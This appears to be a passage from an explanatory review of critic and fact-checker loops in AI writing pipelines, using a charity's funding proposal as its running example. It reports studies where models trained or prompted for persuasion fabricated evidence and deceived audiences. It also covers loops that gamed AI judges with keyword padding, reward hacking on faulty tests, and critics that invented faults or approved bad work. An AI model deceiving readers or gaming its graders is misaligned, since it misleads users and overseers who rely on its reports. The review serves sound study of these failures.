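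The paper's abstract also combines figures from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. The simpler method raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain in votes from Llama with a rise in disinformation from Qwen.

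GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won every contest, they would have added just 1.3 points to the 50% win rate expected by chance, but the actual gain was 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from writing that GPT-4o did not count as misleading, and the extra falsehoods may be a side effect of learning to write that way.

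El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, income and similar facts instead of a personal biography. The trained models won again, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average. The social media average combined a 77% rise in Qwen's disinformation under text feedback with a slight fall in Llama's. Competition for an audience therefore does not increase every kind of falsehood in every model.

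They also asked people to compare product descriptions by the untrained Llama and the version trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the simulated result, so the appeal carried over to real readers. The comparison did not test whether the false claims helped, because nobody asked participants to check facts. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications that simulated users let through.

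### Other experiments with training

A later experiment found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. One model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence it cited outside the list was a fabrication. Another model played a juror, who gave a probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's three messages. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

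Training Qwen3-4B increased how far it moved a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, from an average of 49 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

Some of these fabrications seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them. A generator trained this way would be a poor checker of its own work.

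*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the risk is greatest where nobody knows the answer. After training for immediate user satisfaction, two older Llama models made positive claims in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where it was negative, up from 11.8%. In the well proposal, the nearest equivalent to an unknown truth is a figure the survey didn't collect, such as the number of children who have fallen ill.

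Not every experiment found a clear increase in deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to mislead did so 51% of the time before any further training. Rewarding it for business results raised the rate by at most 8 points, which could be chance, while one form of training toward honesty lowered it to 40%. The researchers caution that their training was limited in scale. A model that already misleads about half the time under an incentive can cause trouble in a pipeline without further training.

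### Loops that change only the text

All of these experiments changed the models' weights, which a prompted pipeline does not do. But the college-essay experiment showed that a model can also optimize for a score through repeated feedback alone. *COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking and found that recent models still do it when they revise code in response to faulty tests.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a competitive loop of this kind. Two agents, each with a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits, bid for a job. GPT-4o played a client who saw only their public statements and chose a winner. After one session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own strategy as text. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private profiles, then counted the deceptive claims.

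The table shows the results when the agents' instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Bids won before rewriting | Bids won after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

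The agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they rewrote their strategies, and the rewriting made false claims more frequent. Wins also rose, but the new strategies may have improved the bids in other ways too. When Ying and colleagues told the agents to favour honest strategies as they rewrote, Gemini won every bid, but about 40% of its turns were deceptive, and it made more than five deceptive claims per session, more than before. The instruction to be honest therefore did not remove the need to check individual claims.

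*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a model that was trying to change their minds. Of eight prompts, the most effective was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

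The facts prompt also made the models less accurate. Under it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to more than nine.

Another of their methods resembles a pipeline in which a critic picks the best of several drafts. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a scoring model trained on earlier conversations selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

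Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the false claims were persuading people. A model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of false claims made no difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People seemed to respond to how much information they received, and models that supplied more of it made more mistakes.

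If that holds for funding proposals, a fact-checker can remove false claims without making a proposal much less competitive, as long as the generator replaces them with true ones. With Wei and colleagues' simulated juror, however, fabrication was among the tactics most strongly linked to a higher probability of conviction, although some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were linked to it too. Political opinions and criminal trials differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that invented evidence sways a model more easily than it sways a person. If so, a critic that stands in for the foundation's reviewer might push the generator toward claims that the real reviewer would not reward.

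A loop can also exploit a judge without making any false claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised a prompt to raise an AI judge's scores. The judge favored certain keywords, so the system made every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the accuracy of the defects they reported stayed the same. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such a trick is more serious in a saved prompt than in a single draft, because the prompt affects every later document. But a developer can read a saved prompt and restore an earlier version.

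### Instructions to please the reader

The conflict can come from a single sentence in a prompt as well as from loops, because that sentence can change a model's accuracy. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. One system prompt made factual accuracy the highest priority. Another said the priority was "to make the user feel satisfied, understood, and agreed with", while still giving a reasonable answer. They paired each prompt with every combination of four kinds of pressure from the user, such as insults or a demand to accept the user's version of reality. The resulting 32 conditions formed a factorial design, which lets researchers estimate the effects of the system prompt and each kind of pressure separately.

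The pleasing prompt lowered correctness in all six models. An and colleagues report the effects as changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An effect the size of Qwen3-Max's would lower a model that was right 90% of the time under the accuracy prompt to about 85%, and one the size of Qwen3-32B's would lower it to about 64%. GPT-5 had the largest drop.

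The comparison had no neutral prompt, so part of the gap may come from the accuracy prompt making the models more careful. A user's order to follow instructions exactly raised correctness in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max but lowered it in the other four models. A developer who tells a generator to satisfy the foundation's reviewer should therefore test the effect on the model being used.

*DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral versions of professional tasks with versions that add pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict of interest. These additions increased deception across nine leading models.

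But an incentive does not always make a model hide the truth. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver wanted to guess the number, but the model earned the most if the guess was too high by a set amount b. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will give only a rough range, which gets rougher as b grows.

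The models mostly reported the true number plus b. If the number was 0.50 and b was 0.12, they typically reported 0.62. When b was zero, they reported the number exactly. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. A receiver who knew b could subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. The foundation's reviewer has no such number to subtract, but a pipeline's fact-checker doesn't need one because it can compare the claim with the survey.

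### How a goal of accuracy can spoil a draft

A stage whose only goal is accuracy can fail in the opposite way. A proposal made up of statements like "The district has wells" would pass any fact-check but would not win.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be accurate. One of them, FACTGRPO, splits an answer into claims and gives a reward whose main part is

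S/(1 + T),

where T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. Suppose a biography makes 10 claims, of which 8 are supported. The reward is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds 30 true claims that have nothing to do with the question, the reward rises to 38/41, or 0.93, although the two errors are still there. The full reward also includes a score for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that it had little influence.

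They found such filler in 36% of the biographies by the model they trained with FACTGRPO, but this doesn't show that the reward caused it. Among the methods that produced full-length biographies, the share ranged from 36% to 46%, so FACTGRPO was at the low end, and its biographies contained fewer claims than the untrained model's. Their training run was also only a tenth as long as the original. The reward allows padding, but a longer run would be needed to show whether a model learns to pad.

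A second method, FAITH, did make the answers worse. Its reward came from short questions with short answers and favoured brevity. When Amatya and colleagues asked the trained model for biographies, it averaged 0.6 claims per answer, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Because it made so few claims, it had the highest accuracy of all the models, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained one.

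In a prompted pipeline, a fact-checker that deletes every doubtful claim shrinks the proposal if no other stage asks for content. If the fact-checker reports only the percentage of supported claims, the generator can raise that percentage by adding filler. The critic helps prevent this because it has to compare rival proposals, and 30 irrelevant facts won't make it favor one.

### Weighted scores and gates

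Suppose the pipeline has written three versions of the well proposal. The critic scores each for appeal, and the fact-checker reports the percentage of claims that the sources support.

| Draft | Appeal | Accuracy | 0.7 × appeal + 0.3 × accuracy | Accuracy at least 95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 98 | 78.4 | Yes |
| B | 82 | 90 | 84.4 | No |
| C | 78 | 97 | 83.7 | Yes |

Draft B has the highest weighted score, but one in ten of its claims is unsupported. If the pipeline instead requires 95% accuracy and then selects the most appealing draft that qualifies, the result is C, which scores four points lower than B on appeal and seven points higher on accuracy.

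The choice of weights decides the result. If w is the weight on appeal, B beats C when

82w + 90(1 − w) > 78w + 97(1 − w),

which means that w must be greater than 7/11, or about 0.64. Between 0.11 and 0.64 the weighted score chooses C, and below 0.11 it chooses A. Few developers could say why the right weight is 0.7 and not 0.6, but here that small change decides whether the unsupported claims reach the foundation.

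Weighted scores cause more trouble once the generator starts to optimise them. With these weights, one extra point of appeal makes up for a loss of more than two points of accuracy. A fourth draft with an appeal of 95 and an accuracy of 60 would score 84.5 and beat the other three. The gate would reject that draft however appealing it was.

A gate still needs a threshold. At 98% the pipeline would send A, at 90% it would send B, and at 99% it would send nothing. A percentage also treats all claims alike, so a draft could pass at 97% with a wrong budget total. One solution is to require support for every figure, date and promise, and apply the percentage only to other claims. Padding a draft with 30 true sentences would then not make up for a false budget line.

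### A cycle between the critic and the fact-checker

A gate controls what leaves the pipeline, but the stages can still undo each other's work before a draft reaches the gate. Suppose the critic and the fact-checker take turns reviewing the draft, and the generator revises it to follow the latest review.

| Edit | What the stage asks for | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | "40,000 people drink from untested wells." |
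| 1 | The critic asks for a stronger statement of the danger | "40,000 people are drinking poisoned water." |
| 2 | The fact-checker finds no evidence that the untested wells are poisoned | "40,000 people drink from untested wells." |
| 3 | The critic asks for a stronger statement of the danger | "40,000 people are drinking poisoned water." |
| 4 | The fact-checker finds no evidence that the untested wells are poisoned | "40,000 people drink from untested wells." |

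Both stages are working correctly, since the critic is right that the sentence is weak and the fact-checker is right that the stronger version is unsupported. Because neither has a record of the earlier exchange, they can keep reversing each other's edits until the software stops them. Which version the foundation reads then depends only on which stage edited last. It reads the false sentence after an odd number of edits and the true one after an even number.

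The solution is a sentence that satisfies both stages. If the survey supports it, the generator could write "Of the 600 wells tested so far, 210 had unsafe levels of arsenic, and 40,000 people drink from wells that nobody has tested," which is both alarming and true. The generator is more likely to find such a sentence if the critic describes the problem ("the reader cannot tell how urgent this is") instead of supplying the words. If the survey contains no such figures, the generator has to keep a weaker sentence, or the charity has to test some wells first.

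### Rules for settling the conflict

Researchers have tested few of the possible rules directly, so the case for them rests mostly on examples like this one. The closest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who treat honesty as a minimum that a persuader must meet before its persuasiveness counts. They compared several ways to reduce fabrication in training and got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a small number of honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A pipeline can give the same guidance and examples in its prompts, but it needs a gate in place of the penalty.

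**Making accuracy a gate** stops the critic from trading truth for appeal, as in *Artificial Organisations*, but it rejects good drafts when the fact-checker wrongly fails them, as happened with GANDR's 95% threshold. It also encourages claims that are too vague to fail. After training, one of El and Zou's models described the watch case as made from "high-quality materials", which no product description can disprove. The fact-checker therefore needs a rule for vague claims too, such as requiring the draft to say what makes the materials high-quality.

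A draft that has passed review should be checked again after every edit, because the edit may have added a new claim. Suppose the proposal has 40 claims and goes through six edits that each change three of them. Checking the whole draft at the start and after every edit takes 280 checks. Checking the whole first draft and then only the changed claims takes 58, but it can miss a claim whose meaning has changed because of an edit elsewhere, such as a new definition of "untested". Adding one full check at the end brings the total to 98. That check has to come after the last edit, including any polishing for style.

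One option is to let the critic propose changes but not write them. As in most loops, the generator makes every change, so it can look for a factually supported way to carry out a suggestion or decline it. Each suggestion requires another call to the generator, which may misinterpret it or weaken a good idea. The generator's instructions must also allow it to decline, since it will otherwise write whatever the critic suggests and any errors will be left for the fact-checker to catch.

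**Limiting the number of rounds.** A limit ends the cycle without resolving the conflict. The software should save each draft that passes the gate and return the best of these, rather than the last version written. Some conflicts will need one more round than the limit allows. Even a low limit does not prevent reward hacking. Wahi shows that how far a system has moved from its original behaviour does not by itself determine how badly it exploits a judge's errors, because a small change may be enough to reach one. A short record of settled disputes can save rounds. If the critic's context includes the line "the survey does not show that the untested wells are poisoned", the critic is less likely to ask again for the claim that they are. But the critic then has information about the sources that the foundation's reviewer will not have.

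**Referring the dispute to a person.** Facts alone can't settle some disputes. For example, whether to promise an end to arsenic poisoning in two years depends on how much risk the charity is willing to take. The software can send such a dispute to a person the first time a stage changes a sentence back. The person needs to see both versions, the relevant passage from the source and each stage's reason. Reading this takes a few minutes if the software sends only the disputed sentence, and much longer if it sends the whole draft. Two disputes per proposal at five minutes each would take ten minutes of someone's time, and the proposal would also have to wait for an answer. The charity's director may be the obvious choice but also wants the grant, so the fact-checker's gate should still apply to whatever the director writes.

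## When does a critic invent faults or approve bad work?

A critic can make two kinds of mistake. It makes a false objection when it reports a fault that the draft does not have, such as complaining that the well proposal's budget leaves out laboratory fees when they are on page 6. Passing a draft that does have a fault, such as a budget whose lines do not add up to the total, is a false approval. A false objection that leads the critic to reject a sound draft, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, is also a false rejection.

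A critic that approves bad work can leave a fault in something later steps depend on, while one that invents a fault wastes at least one revision, and the generator may spoil a good passage trying to fix it.

### Why pressing for more faults produces false ones

Suppose the critic's instructions set how confident it must be that a fault is real before reporting it. The well proposal has 12 real faults. The table shows what the critic might report under three different instructions.

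| Instruction | Faults reported | Real | False | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only what is certainly wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Report what is probably wrong | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Report anything that might be wrong | 36 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

With the third instruction, the critic finds two more real faults than with the second, but it also reports 22 more false ones. It has already listed the clearest faults, so the items it adds are increasingly doubtful.

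The F1 score from Song's tests combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first instruction gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.25, and the third gives a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.75. Both have an F1 of 0.375, compared with 0.58 for the second. A low F1 therefore doesn't show whether a critic objects too much or too little. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the task.

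### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training made the model more likely to write critiques like those they ranked highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

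CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The paper's abstract reports this as a preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports it as a preference over ChatGPT's.

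CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues built a way to control this trade-off. Their software produced 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

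r + λn,

where r is a predicted quality rating, n is the number of passages criticised, and λ is a weight that the researchers choose. A larger λ favours longer critiques. Their four settings produced critiques of two to five passages on average. The longer ones were more thorough but contained more false claims, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

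CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reader agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore found faults that people had missed, but in the other 76% of cases, its objection was wrong or too minor to lower the rating substantially.

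The 24% may also include some mistakes by the readers. OpenAI acknowledged that an invented bug sometimes led trainers to label an answer wrongly. But contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and the resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own and were about as thorough.

### How sure should a critic be before it objects?

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of a comment:

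pS − V − (1 − p)F.

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further harm from a false alarm. The comment is worth making when this value is above zero, which means that

p > (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose someone at the charity needs 5 minutes to check an objection, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If an error in the budget total would take two hours to sort out later, the critic should report it whenever it is more than 15% sure the error is real. If a clumsy phrase would take only 6 minutes to fix later, the critic should be at least 95% sure before reporting it. A developer could tell the critic to report serious faults on suspicion and minor ones only when it is nearly certain.

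Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. For the automated checks that train code-writing models, they accepted more false alarms in return for missing fewer bugs, because no person has to read each false alarm.

At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

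Giving a critic better information can reduce both kinds of mistake. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. A reviewer that sees only the change might report that a safety check is missing when the check is in another file.

### Invented flaws in reviews of research papers

Some critics invent fewer faults and approve less bad work than others. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewers with human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. A Gemini model read each paper and rejected any reported flaw that was made up, rested on a misreading or made an unreasonable demand.

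Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, and the judge rejected about 3.6% of the flaws it reported. CycleReviewer found 22% of the critical flaws, and the judge rejected about 16.2% of its reports. Human reviews found 31% of the critical flaws. A critic that reports more faults than another is therefore not necessarily less precise, and the trade-off between reporting more faults and being precise applies mainly to pushing the same critic to report more.

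The judge seldom rejected a flaw, especially a general complaint, so both rejection rates are minimums. The same leniency may have raised Reviewer2's recall, which was measured against a list of the critical flaws that any reviewer raised and the judge accepted. A reviewer that raised many objections therefore supplied much of the list used to score it.

Some of Reviewer2's false objections were that a paper had left something out. One was that a paper did not adequately explain how much computation its method needed compared with simpler ones, although the paper reported that its method took 4,292 seconds and a common alternative took 5,443. Such objections are easy to get wrong because a critic has to check the whole document to establish that something is missing.

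### "Adversarial Review": when two agents agree too easily

A second critic could filter out the first one's false objections. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a loop in which a reviewer comments on code and a critic checks the review for spurious comments and missed bugs. The two exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds, and the code stays the same throughout. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

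The loop was tested on 100 proposed changes to real software. A GPT-5.2 judge compared each method's comments with those of human reviewers.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic, original prompt | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised prompt | 0.533 |

With the original prompt, the loop did worse than a single reviewer. Pressure to agree led to false objections in one case and a false approval in another. In the first, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. In the second, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without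 citing any code, the critic gave way, and the final review omitted the bug.

The original prompt let the critic either agree or disagree. The revised prompt let it agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts a comment, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer could no longer settle it with a confident reply and had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out.

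The improvement from 0.457 to 0.533 is encouraging, but Qiu and Gill revised the prompt after studying failures on the same 100 changes, so the new prompt may work less well on others. Its lead over two independent reviewers was only 0.03, and Qiu and Gill reported no significance test. The judge may also have penalised valid comments about bugs that the human reviewers missed.

The original loop did much better at helping a generator write code. On 105 programming problems, 87% of programs passed their tests with the loop, compared with 77% without any review. A false objection lowers the pass rate only if the generator acts on it and breaks the program.

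In a separate test on repairs to real software, the reviewer asked about a use of the program that the task had not mentioned, and the critic did not dismiss the question as irrelevant. The generator made extra changes to deal with it, and the repair failed. A single agent without a reviewer had made a smaller repair that passed.

### "Refute-or-Promote": reviewers told to disprove a claim

False objections also burden people outside the pipeline. The software project curl stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, tried to prevent such reports by having agents challenge each suspected defect before anyone outside the pipeline saw it. The work lasted 31 days and covered seven targets, including security software, compilers and the C++ standard.

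An agent told to assess or improve a report may just accept it. Agarwal therefore told some agents to prove that a suspected defect was not real. Others argued that it was, and a coordinating agent compared the two sides.

In the first stage, the refuting agents saw only the claim and not the argument for it, which might have anchored their judgement. In the second stage, one refuting agent saw the full record, another saw only the claim, and a third, which used a stronger model, saw a selected summary. Surviving candidates then went through a practical test and a review by a model from another family.

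The process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. In the two projects that used the finished procedure but hadn't helped shape it, it rejected 25 of 30. These rates don't show that the reviewers were right, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have a rejection rate of 100%. Outside experts later accepted many of the surviving findings, which is better evidence that the process avoided false reports. But nobody measured how many real defects it rejected.

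In one case, ten reviewers unanimously agreed that a widely used encryption library had a flaw. An agent with a fresh context ran a practical test and found that the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all relied on the same mistaken assumption. In another case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought it could not matter in practice. An agent given the opposite task of looking for ways it could matter found one, and the project restored the finding.

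Agarwal argues that unanimity alone should not raise confidence, because similar models can make the same error. The two cases show that unanimous reviewers can be wrong in either direction, but not how often. Finding out would also require counting the cases in which the reviewers were unanimous and right.

Agarwal assembled the final procedure afterwards from rules written as problems arose and did not test the stages separately, so the results can't show how much the mandate to refute or the claim-only reviewers contributed. One experienced person also ran the whole project and could overrule the agents.

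### Using an outside test

The test of the encryption library was more reliable than the ten reviewers because its result did not depend on their shared assumption. After the failure, Agarwal required practical evidence before reporting any security flaw. RLAC's outside validator similarly protects training from false claims of error.

Agarwal partly blames the original mistake on a habit from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents could only reason about the text. The agents reasoned about the encryption library in the same way, even though they could have tested it. A pipeline should therefore have an explicit instruction to run a test whenever one is available.

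A test can also be wrong. In another of Agarwal's projects, a test appeared to confirm a flaw, but it had measured the result of its own calculation instead of the software's behaviour. A person or another stage has to check that the test measures the right thing.

For the well proposal, software could add up the budget and check the total in the draft. That would settle an objection about the arithmetic but would not reveal that the charity had forgotten to budget for transport. Tests are therefore better at dismissing specific false objections than at preventing false approvals.

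### Using a critic from another model family

Models from different companies may make different mistakes. In Agarwal's project, the final critic came from a different model family and rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages, roughly 3% of all rejections. The share was small because the earlier stages had already removed most of the false candidates. In one project, this critic also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that reviewers from the first family had approved.

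Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, give a clearer example of disagreement. Their system tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. It claimed to have a proof 12 times, and each time three verifiers, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, reviewed the proof and all had to approve it. In three of the 12 cases, the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected, so a system with only the Gemini verifier would have reported the problem as solved.

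These approvals were probably false, since Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem, but no expert checked the three proofs. Xu and colleagues also did not run the same verifier several times. A second Gemini review might have rejected the proofs too, in which case the protection came from reviewing them twice rather than from using a different model family. Song's comparison of reviewers from different companies did not resolve this question either.

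The system also had a serious fault in how it recorded verdicts. In 10 of the 12 events, the Claude verifier returned an error or an answer that the software could not read, and the software recorded this as a rejection without alerting the researchers. Because all three verifiers had to approve, even a correct proof would have failed. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection.

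Requiring every critic to approve a draft causes false rejections even when all the critics work properly. If three independent critics each wrongly reject 10% of good drafts, together they reject 27% of them (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271).

Objections can also mislead later stages. The proof-search system saved useful results in a shared library, and 24 of the 93 results it added came from critiques of rejected proofs. One of these was a correction to a proof's arithmetic, stored as if it were an established result. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed later proofs. A pipeline that stores past objections should also record which draft each one concerned and why the critic raised it.

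### Requiring evidence with every objection

Another remedy is to ignore any objection that the critic cannot support. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a contest between models. One model sets a mathematics question, another answers it, and the first may then object to the answer. Every objection must include a witness, which is evidence that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to a claimed result or a step with incorrect algebra.

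The other models judge whether the critic's objection to an answer is valid, and a person decides if they disagree. The critic wins the round if the objection is valid. Otherwise, the model that answered wins. A critic therefore cannot gain by objecting to everything.

A judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Even when GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, the final ranking of the eight models was nearly the same. Marro and colleagues separately checked the models' critiques against GPT-5.4's judgments, which they treated as correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, although the models' own answers were right only 16% to 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 can be wrong, but the difference suggests that weak models can recognise errors they would have made themselves.

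The rule does less to prevent false approvals, since an answer passes if no critic finds an error in it. To estimate how often critics missed errors, Marro and colleagues compared answers to the same question that no critic had refuted. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was probably wrong. Most of these pairs involved weaker models. The figure excludes cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, so it doesn't show how many errors got past the critics.

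The rule also works only where a critic can demonstrate a fault. The critic of the well proposal can support its objection to the number of households by citing the survey page that counts people, but it can't prove that the opening is dull. A pipeline that ignored every unproven objection would lose much of the critic's advice. A developer could require evidence for factual objections and pass the others to the generator as optional suggestions. When the critic claims that something is missing, such as laboratory fees in a budget, it could list the places where it looked, so that another stage can check them before the generator adds the fees a second time.

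## Do critic loops make answers more accurate?

When a task has a known right answer, researchers can count what a critic loop gains and loses. A repair turns a wrong answer right, and damage turns a right answer wrong. If the generator revises only the answers that the critic rejects, then

change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those rejected × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those rejected × share of those damaged).

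### One set of answers, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured every term in this formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed those answers: Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised the answer once.

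| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Repaired | Right answers rejected | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52% |

For self-review, the formula gives

(0.48 × 41/48 × 9/41) − (0.52 × 18/52 × 3/18) = 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06.

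That six-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.146), while the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b almost certainly was not (p = 0.0005). The difference between the two final scores could also be due to chance (p = 0.238). The reviewers differed most clearly in false rejections. Flash-Lite rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2% of them.

Self-review did little damage only because the generator, Flash-Lite, returned the same answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. After each of the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In one case, the correct answer was 17 circles, but the reviewer cited a theorem about triangles to argue that there must be fewer, and Flash-Lite changed its answer to 7. If all 18 false rejections had led to wrong answers, accuracy after self-review would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%. A developer should therefore check the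 critic's false rejections before making the generator follow criticism more closely.

The Llama reviewer had no effect on the results but doubled the number of tokens. It praised one solution for correctly calculating an area and arriving at 6, when the correct answer was 133.

This was a small experiment with one generator and only problems with numerical answers. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The limits still cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which can only lower the share of errors the reviewer caught but may also have made its false rejections look rarer than they were. Like Song's comparison of reviewers, the experiment can't separate the effect of using another model family from that of using a better reviewer.

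### "Detection Without Correction": changing one wrong answer for another

Even with the better reviewer, Flash-Lite repaired fewer than half of the 27 wrong answers that the reviewer rejected. It replaced 12 with different wrong answers and left three unchanged.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports this pattern in 14 combinations of model, problem set and method. The methods were self-review and debate, in which three copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. The paper counts any changed answer as "detection", even though the model may not have identified an error.

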